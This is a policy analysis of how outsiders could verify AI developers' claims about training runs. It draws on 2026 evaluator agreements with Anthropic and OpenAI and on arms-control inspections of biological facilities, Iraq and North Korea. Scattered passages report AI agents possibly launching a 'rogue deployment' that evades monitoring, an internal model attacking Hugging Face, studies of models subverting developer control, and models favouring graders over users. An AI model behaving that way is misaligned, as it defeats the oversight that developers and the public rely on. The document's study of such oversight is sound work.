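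The firm can therefore refuse to hand over a copy of the data, but it can't refuse all examination of it. Inspectors could recompute random stretches of the training run to check whether the declared data produced the checkpoints. To look for rare prohibited items, they would need to run a search program over the whole dataset, because a small sample could easily miss them. Reading the dataset would take about nine hours, roughly as long as copying it. The firm could inspect the program beforehand and limit its output to a count of matches. The search would still miss anything the firm had disguised well enough.

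A random sample of reinforcement learning environments already limits what inspectors see. So if the firm claims that training did not reward dangerous behaviour, inspectors need to see the environments they drew, the scoring programs and the transcripts. The firm can replace customers' names with codes and keep everything on its own computers. It can also withhold the environments that inspectors did not draw, as long as the sample is large enough to give the agreed level of confidence.

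The firm can't be allowed to replace an environment the inspector has chosen. If only one of 147 environments rewards dangerous behaviour, a firm that can veto a single choice can always keep that one out of the sample, so even a rarely used veto could defeat the inspection. If an environment contains classified material or instructions for an attack, a cleared inspector or a trusted third party should examine it instead.

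Inspectors can check a pause or the declared methods without taking the model weights away. They have to calculate the hash of a checkpoint and recompute part of the training, both of which require a computer to process the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters occupies a terabyte. If the firm lets only one megabyte a day leave the inspection computer, stealing the weights would take about 2,700 years. This limit does not protect the model's architecture.

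The firm can also refuse to let inspectors change its working model, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest type of access. Recomputation changes only a copy, which the firm can delete afterwards. But if the firm only lets inspectors query the model, it fails the criterion for both claims. The firm could withhold the weights entirely for a claim about a compute limit.

### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

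Governments came close to adopting managed access for biological facilities in 2001. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal verification system, and member states had spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to add one. Tibor Toth, who chaired the talks, had turned a 343-page draft full of unresolved alternatives into a 218-page compromise. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the compromise included mandatory declarations of relevant facilities, randomly selected visits to check them, and challenge investigations of suspected violations. Klotz and colleagues noted that an earlier draft already contained managed-access rules almost identical to those for chemical weapons.

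On 25 July 2001, Mahley announced that the United States could not support the compromise and that no changes would fix it. The talks required consensus, so this effectively ended them. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, the United States proposed terminating the negotiating group's mandate on the last day of a review conference that December, and the conference then suspended its work.

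The drug industry had argued for years that inspections could expose its secrets. A 1999 American bill noted that one strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The industry accepted declarations and challenge investigations but opposed routine visits, which it thought were not worth the risk to firms' secrets and reputations. FAS considered routine visits essential.

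Mahley's objections closely matched the industry's. He said that firms would have to use the protocol's protections extensively and still could not be sure that inspectors had learned nothing valuable. He added that covering equipment might look suspicious, and that competitors or hostile governments could exploit the suspicion. But at a press conference the same day, he denied that lobbying by the drug industry had determined the decision (transcript in USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He also said that challenge investigations, which the industry accepted, were not among the main American difficulties. The similarity between his objections and the industry's suggests that the industry had influence, but doesn't show how much. Some industry experts were willing to help make inspections work. CSIS, an American think tank, recruited more than a dozen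 senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections.

Mahley's other main objection, unrelated to secrecy, was that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Thousands or tens of thousands of American facilities might be relevant, and almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, whereas the chemicals used to make chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants. Dando and Whitby (2025) recount that in 2010 Mahley called the chemical treaty a "second albatross" for the talks because so many Western delegations had treated it as their model. They add that his later reflections point to a more complicated situation inside the American government, which also contributed to the talks' failure.

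Mock inspections gave some support to his doubts. An article from the Arms Control Association reports that inspectors visiting legal facilities came away less confident that the facilities complied than they had been before, because legitimate vaccine and drug production looked too much like weapons work. Only investigations of specific alleged uses of weapons could settle whether a violation had occurred.

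Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Russia, which many suspected of running a secret weapons programme, wanted to define quantities of dangerous agents that states could hold without suspicion. It also initially proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise challenge investigations. Developing countries wanted guaranteed technical and financial aid, and some, led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China, sought to dismantle export controls. Ward's claim can't be tested because the United States withdrew first, and he infers some of the motives from negotiating positions. But the disagreements he describes were serious enough that the industry's fears can't fully explain the failure.

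The criterion helps separate the two American objections. Managed access can resolve a dispute over secrets only if full access would let inspectors answer the question. If Mahley was right that it would not, better protection for the drug companies' secrets would not have saved the protocol.

Large training runs are easier to inspect in this respect. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could concentrate on the 5–10 biggest companies, and a data centre's logs can show what its chips did. Reinforcement learning environments are closer to the biological case, because training a model to find software flaws for engineers to repair may look much like training it to attack. Firms and inspectors could avoid one of the problems Mahley raised by agreeing on standard coverings for every site, so that using them would not suggest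 guilt.

### Protecting secrets while checking the evidence

Inspectors can already work on the firm's devices, in its building, with no way to copy files out. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys, passwords that expire automatically, and logs of what evaluators do. These measures require no new technology and work for frontier runs as well as small ones. But the firm controls what appears on the screen, and its activity logs may show which records inspectors find suspicious, so staff involved in the inspected training should not have access to those logs until the visit is over. OpenAI handles the separate question of what inspectors may later publish through rules on withholding and redaction.

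A sealed room gives inspectors more protection against false data. Both sides check the room and its computers, then cut all outside connections. The firm brings its files, and the inspectors bring their program and the hashes the firm submitted during training. Only the agreed result leaves the room, and the firm erases or keeps everything else. Firms could use this method today for documents, logs, transcripts and small calculations.

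Recomputing parts of a frontier run is much more demanding. In the earlier example, the run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every ten minutes. A sealed cluster of 1,000 equally efficient chips would need almost 17 hours to recompute one ten-minute stretch. In three weeks it could check 30 stretches, which gives only a 26% chance of detecting a violation that affects 1% of them. Checking 299 stretches in the same time would require about 10,000 chips, worth $300 million at $30,000 each.

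Storage is another obstacle. At 7 terabytes each, the checkpoints would fill about 91 petabytes. Hourly checkpoints would need only a sixth of the space, but each stretch between checkpoints would take six times as long to recompute. The firm could lend some of its own chips, but then the inspectors would have to check that it had not tampered with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists, as one of the tasks still to be done, building small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

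Computing hardware that both sides trust could make this process routine. The firm needs to know that the hardware won't leak its secrets, and the inspector needs to know that the results are not false. Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that would analyse secret data and release only the conclusions. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so if they made a serious effort for five years.

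One difficulty is proving that a finished chip matches its published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this an open research problem and predicts that people will be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Cryptography can already protect some evidence with little overhead, as with the hashes that the firm submits during training. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the firm's secrets but doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. During a training pause, for example, many chips would still be serving customers.

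A zero-knowledge proof would reveal more about the calculation. It lets a firm prove that a particular program produced a particular result from hidden data, while revealing nothing else about that data. The firm could prove that running the declared code on the data it had hashed turned one checkpoint into the next. But generating such a proof takes far more computation than the original calculation. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving ten minutes of training would occupy all 100,000 chips for a week, and proving the whole run would take about 246 years. Even a complete proof would cover only the declared run.

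## The access Anthropic and OpenAI granted by agreement in 2026

Sealed clusters and cryptographic proofs cannot yet verify a frontier training run, so outsiders' access in 2026 depended on what developers agreed to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI at first allowed short visits to examine narrow questions. The companies agreed to longer stays after their chief executives made public promises in September.

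### The visits of February to August

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents to test it, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, but it did not examine a training run.

METR also ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. *Frontier Risk Report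 (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could redact their own non-public information, but METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the exercise without public notice if it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

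METR says it depends on good relations with the companies. It contested few types of redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. METR's openness about this makes its published findings easier to trust, but because of the omissions, a lack of criticism in the report is only weak evidence that a company did well.

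The next visit followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and was testing with reduced safeguards. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could therefore study records of the attack but not try to reproduce the model's behaviour, and they had limited means of checking whether the records were complete.

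METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, apparently for a separate review of how the company monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices that could not leave the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

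OpenAI received a 61-page report on this review, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it redacted. These terms were stricter than those of the *Frontier Risk Report*, even though the researchers had seen more of the company from the inside.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

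On 12 September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, with "employee-like access". The phrase does not specify which employees' level of access the evaluators would have.

OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for a false claim about a past training run, because the company can't change the run and would only delay the bad news.

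Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a statement quoted by IT Pro, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, unlike the Illinois law that requires annual audits of large frontier developers.

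An assessment of safety controls mostly audits procedures, so a company could pass it without showing anyone how much compute it used. The accord therefore gives outsiders a reason to ask for access, but does not clearly entitle them to the evidence they would need to verify a claim about training.

Google, Meta and xAI had not announced embedded assessors by the end of November, though Google and Meta had shared models and information with METR for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but Nadella warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. All six signatories of the accord are American, so it covers no developers based elsewhere.

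### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards.

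According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", speak directly to staff and watch models develop during training. Anthropic also wants them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. As described, this arrangement comes closer than any of the other agreements to what verifying a pause would require. However, Anthropic said at the time that the details were "still being worked out", so the announcement does not show which records Accenture could demand or what Anthropic could refuse.

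On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

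Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms come close to the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affects a conclusion.

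The exception for architecture could still affect a claim about compute. The number of active parameters is a detail of the architecture, and outsiders need it to estimate how many operations a run required. If Anthropic had that number removed, METR could check the calculation, but readers would have to trust METR's result.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

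Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners American regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He offers no data, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his concern about workload, because its three investigators had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. Six people could still check one well-defined claim thoroughly.

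### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said each would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needed. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff.

Apollo Research has the most working time of the assessors whose team size and length of stay are public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo is investigating subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. It will look at training incentives, tests, whether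 the model's reasoning would reveal subversion, and what happens during internal use.

In the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo needs such records for the "process reviews" it had proposed earlier. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

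Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and other undesirable behaviour after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and runs through the year-end holidays. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

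Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in training, because a new frontier model is internal until its release. If Transluce found that such a model behaved dangerously, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but not the public.

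Goodfire's agreement to analyse models during training runs has the vaguest public terms of the four.

The table compares the agreements that have enough published detail, along with the summer's monitoring review. A dash means the published accounts give no specific term.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring review | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI, alignment assessment | Transluce at OpenAI |
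|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Offices, accompanied | Office space | Works within OpenAI | – | Offices |
| Checkpoints | – | Comparable to risk assessment teams | Selected models and training checkpoints | Samples from one run | A handful of models |
| Training data | – | Comparable to risk assessment teams | Relevant data and intervention records | Samples of training transcripts from one run | Many transcripts from earlier runs |
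| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others through OpenAI | – | Pre-approved researchers |
| Internal messages | – | – | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Grounds for withholding | – | – | Infeasibility, security, intellectual property | Anything outside "agreed access" | OpenAI decides on each request |
| Redaction | Sensitive information; researchers may not disclose redactions | Narrow categories; METR may explain and dispute them | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | – | Non-public information; Transluce may say if it affected conclusions |
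| Publication | Broad summary | No prior approval needed | Two reports | – | Report on released models only |

None of the published terms mentions entry to a data centre. In these agreements, "on site" means in an office, where evaluators can read information displayed on the company's computers but cannot count its chips.

### METR and OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run

METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI concerns a specific frontier training run. According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample relevant checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and records of OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment.

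This combination lets METR trace dangerous behaviour in a checkpoint back to the training transcripts and see whether OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that changes during the run are worth studying, because it found that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

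METR can set its own priorities, but only within the run OpenAI selected and the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The announced list for this run does not mention code, but METR would need it to find an error in how the rewards reached the model.

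A clean sample would also mean little if OpenAI, and not METR, decided which checkpoints and transcripts were "relevant".

The agreed resources could also limit inspection. Having AI agents analyse the 44,000 transcripts in the earlier example would cost about $1.4 million, even at a tenth of the Hugging Face investigation's cost per transcript.

OpenAI also preliminarily agreed to let METR conduct another assessment of its monitoring systems. The assessment could show whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour, which affects how much METR can infer from the monitoring records of the large run.

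### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint because Transluce knows its contract and has an interest in making its access sound impressive.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. The lack of access to Slack poses a similar problem, because assessors can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, and internal conversations are one of the main ways to find out.

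In a statement reported by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its key safety claims.

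Ahmad's argument is somewhat persuasive. An assessor testing one claim doesn't need to read every message in the company, and Apollo has substantial access to checkpoints, training data and intervention records. The argument about standards is weaker. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI could have copied the minimum conditions the AI Evaluator Forum had published in September, or the broader terms Anthropic had announced with METR a month before OpenAI's agreements.

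Thezvi welcomes the agreements as valuable work by credible assessors that nobody forced OpenAI to arrange, but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His assessment seems right, because the November agreements gave outsiders more access to OpenAI's training than any of the summer visits but were still much narrower than what Altman had promised.

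Critics also question the evaluators' independence. AFP reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter about this on 18 September. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

The evaluators differ in how well they fit these conditions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties like these give METR reason to disclose them and a second organisation reason to check its most important conclusions, but they don't show that METR's findings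 are biased.

Accenture's position is more difficult. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The letter would allow a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose business elsewhere if it offended a major developer.

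In thezvi's view, Goodfire's agreement resembles ordinary contract work. The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might later be sold still has a reason to keep a potential buyer happy.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

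Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz quotes that report in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on his blog thezvi, and adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It gave no details of the violations, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI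 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak gives a different account in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

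The dismissals and OpenAI's official reason for them are therefore established, but it is unclear what information the researchers disclosed, whether this broke a clear rule, and whether their criticism of OpenAI played any part. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of what OpenAI told them are consistent with the Journal's report that the issue was information shared with an outside organisation, but nobody has independently confirmed these accounts.

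Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI announced further work with METR. The three researchers also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Nobody has published a measure of such an effect, but it is plausible whichever side is right, because employees saw OpenAI dismiss a colleague whose job was to talk to METR, and OpenAI did not publicly explain which conversation or document was not permitted.

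Even a moderate effect would make interviews less reliable. If half of the people who know about a secret run are too afraid to speak, the chance of success in the earlier example of 30 random interviews falls from 46% to 26%.

OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff may partly counteract this fear among those on it, because they know they are allowed to talk, but it probably makes things worse for everyone else. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee cannot speak to them confidentially. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This should help, although encouragement alone does not protect employees from dismissal.

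### Which claims about training the agreements could verify

These agreements come closest to verifying the claim that training did not reward dangerous behaviour. METR's samples from the large run and Apollo's examination of training incentives both address it directly. Either assessor could refute the claim for a particular run by finding a dangerous action that earned a high reward. Confirming the claim would require more, including a complete list of the reinforcement learning environments and scheduling logs to show that OpenAI had not left out any training. At most, the assessors are likely to establish that they found no such rewards in the records they received.

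OpenAI's general list of resources covers several parts of the training record that are relevant to checking declared data and methods. An assessor with access to code, data and checkpoints might notice contradictions between them. But none of the announced terms gives assessors the hashes and computing power needed for recomputation, so they could not confirm that the developer used what it declared.

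The agreements do little to help verify a compute limit or the claim that no other large run took place. Verifying either requires a chip count and scheduling logs checked against an independent source. METR's access at Anthropic might include some of the logs, if the company's risk assessment teams can read them, but it would not include entry to the data centres. Anthropic or OpenAI may also do much of its computing on rented chips, whose owners are not parties to these agreements.

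None of the agreements could verify a pause either, though METR's assessment of the large run could provide useful evidence. If METR is now sampling the run that OpenAI said in August was on hold, a checkpoint dated during the hold could show that the run had continued. A gap in the checkpoint dates would be much weaker evidence of a pause, because OpenAI could have trained a copy that METR never sees.

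## How inspections of states broke down over access to sites

Iraq, North Korea and Iran were legally required to admit inspectors, but all three kept them out of places they wanted to see. Those inspectors had much stronger rights than any AI evaluator has today. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could decide what to show outsiders. The disputes with the three states help us judge how much a right of access can achieve when the inspected party resists.

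### Iraq, 1991–1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. UNSCOM's inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site and copy any relevant record. The Council was to keep sanctions on oil exports in place until Iraq had disarmed.

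In September 1991, a team under the American inspector David Kay found papers in Baghdad describing a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials seized them and returned only some. The next day, at another building, the team refused to give up what it had found, and Iraqi guards held all 44 inspectors in the car park for four days. Iraq accused Kay of working for American intelligence and objected that the papers included personnel files. It let the team leave with the papers after the two sides agreed to make a joint inventory. Iraq had no legal case, because the inspectors had an explicit right to copy records. But its concern about the personnel files had some basis, because they identified scientists whom an enemy might want to find.

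On 5 July 1992, UNSCOM inspectors tried to enter the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad, where they believed Iraq kept records of banned weapons. Iraq refused, saying that a search of a civilian ministry would violate its sovereignty. The inspectors watched the exits from their cars for 17 days and left on 22 July, after a man tried to stab one of them. Under a compromise, a team with no members from the countries that had fought Iraq searched the building on 28 July and found nothing relevant. This was weak evidence about what the ministry had held on 5 July, because nobody had watched the building since the inspectors left six days earlier.

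By 1996, UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq hid evidence, which led it to the security services and the military units that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq blocked several of these inspections. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, then issued special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive, to protect secrets unrelated to the inspections. Inspectors would wait at the entrance for a senior Iraqi official, and only four would go in at first. Iraq promised to admit them promptly and to leave everything in place while they waited, but the wait gave it time to destroy evidence. In September 1997, inspectors seeking access to one such site filmed guards moving files, burning papers and emptying cans of ash into a river.

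That October, Iraq gave UNSCOM's American staff a week to leave. When it expelled them in November, Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, withdrew nearly everyone else because he would not let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality. They all returned a week later, but in January Iraq blocked another team, objecting that most of its members were American or British.

Iraq also declared Saddam Hussein's "presidential sites" off limits. Butler's *Report on the visit to Baghdad from 12 to 16 December 1997* (1997) describes policy talks dominated by access to sites, documents and people. The eight presidential sites that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's memorandum opened in February 1998 contained more than 1,000 buildings, so exempting them would have kept inspectors out of a great deal of office and storage space.

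### The withdrawal of December 1998

Iraq ended all of UNSCOM's work on 31 October 1998. According to the United Nations, the inspectors left on 11 November and returned on 17 November, after Iraq reversed its decision. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States and Britain warned that they would bomb Iraq without consultation or negotiation if Butler reported another breach.

Annan's *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) includes two assessments of the previous four weeks. The IAEA found that Iraq had given its nuclear inspectors the cooperation they needed. Butler concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. The two bodies asked Iraq for different things. The IAEA had few questions left and spent much of the month revisiting known sites, collecting environmental samples and servicing cameras. UNSCOM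 wanted records that Iraq claimed not to have.

Butler described six sites where one team had looked for hidden weapons material.

- At a military base and a security service's cable office, Iraq called the sites sensitive but set no conditions.
- A building that looked like a private home turned out to be one.
- Iraq had emptied the former headquarters of its Special Security Organization and would not disclose where the contents were.
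- It had also cleared relevant material from the offices of its weapons-industry corporation, apparently because it expected the visit.
- At a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, Iraq invoked the 1996 rules and demanded a formal letter explaining what the team was looking for. The team did not get the access it wanted.

The inspectors entered five of the six sites, but at two of those they had little chance of learning what Iraq had kept there. UNSCOM had also requested 12 sets of documents. Iraq answered one request, with 64 pages that did not seem to contain the information UNSCOM needed.

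Iraq's representative told the Security Council that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections. Reuters' *IRAQ* reported that diplomats in Baghdad had also questioned whether some of the incidents were serious. That rate, less than 2%, is a poor measure of cooperation, because a state can cooperate at most sites and obstruct inspectors only at the few where it is hiding something.

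Butler withdrew his staff, and American and British air strikes began on 16 December while the Council was still discussing the reports. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

### Concealment and spying

UNSCOM had good evidence of concealment. Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures to keep some banned capabilities. It often claimed that documents did not exist, and then inspectors found them or Iraq produced them. On 18 July 1998, an UNSCOM team at Air Force headquarters found a document recording Iraq's use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. Iraq took the document back and would only "consider" the relevant parts with UNSCOM's experts in the presence of Annan's envoy (United Nations, 1998).

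Iraq's complaints about spying also had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence engineers working as UN technicians had installed eavesdropping equipment in Iraq without Butler's knowledge. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, alleged that the spying had helped the United States choose bombing targets. Butler denied that intelligence agencies had exploited the commission. Nobody disputed that UNSCOM relied on foreign intelligence. It used pictures from an American U-2 spy plane, and Ritter and others took some of them to Israel for analysis with the commission's permission.

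Fear of espionage could explain why Iraq kept Americans away from its president's guards, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Iraq withheld a record of bombs dropped a decade earlier. The reports of spying came out after the inspections had ended, so they aren't evidence that Iraq knew of any particular operation when it refused access. But they make its general suspicion look more reasonable than it did at the time.

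### North Korea's two waste sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which sets out the inspectors' rights, took effect only in April 1992. North Korea then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

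Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and the composition of both depends on how the reactor used the fuel. The IAEA's samples of plutonium and waste did not match. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its Director General, Hans Blix, compared them to gloves from different pairs. The mismatch implied that more plutonium and more waste existed, but the analysis could not show whether there were grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix put the waste at about 200 cubic metres per kilogram of plutonium, which made the waste much easier to look for.

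American satellite images pointed to two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies them as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site. IAEA officials had visited Building 500 in September 1992, and their hosts told them it had one storey. But pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the Old Waste Site, someone had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

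The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of undeclared places if it considered its information inadequate. The articles reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) made this access subject to North Korea's agreement. If North Korea disagreed, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, could declare the inspection essential and urgent and call on the country to comply without delay. The Board could not force entry, but it could report continued refusal to the UN Security Council.

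Blix formally requested the inspection on 9 February 1993, the agency's first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea objected that both places were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The Board endorsed the request on 25 February. North Korea then cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

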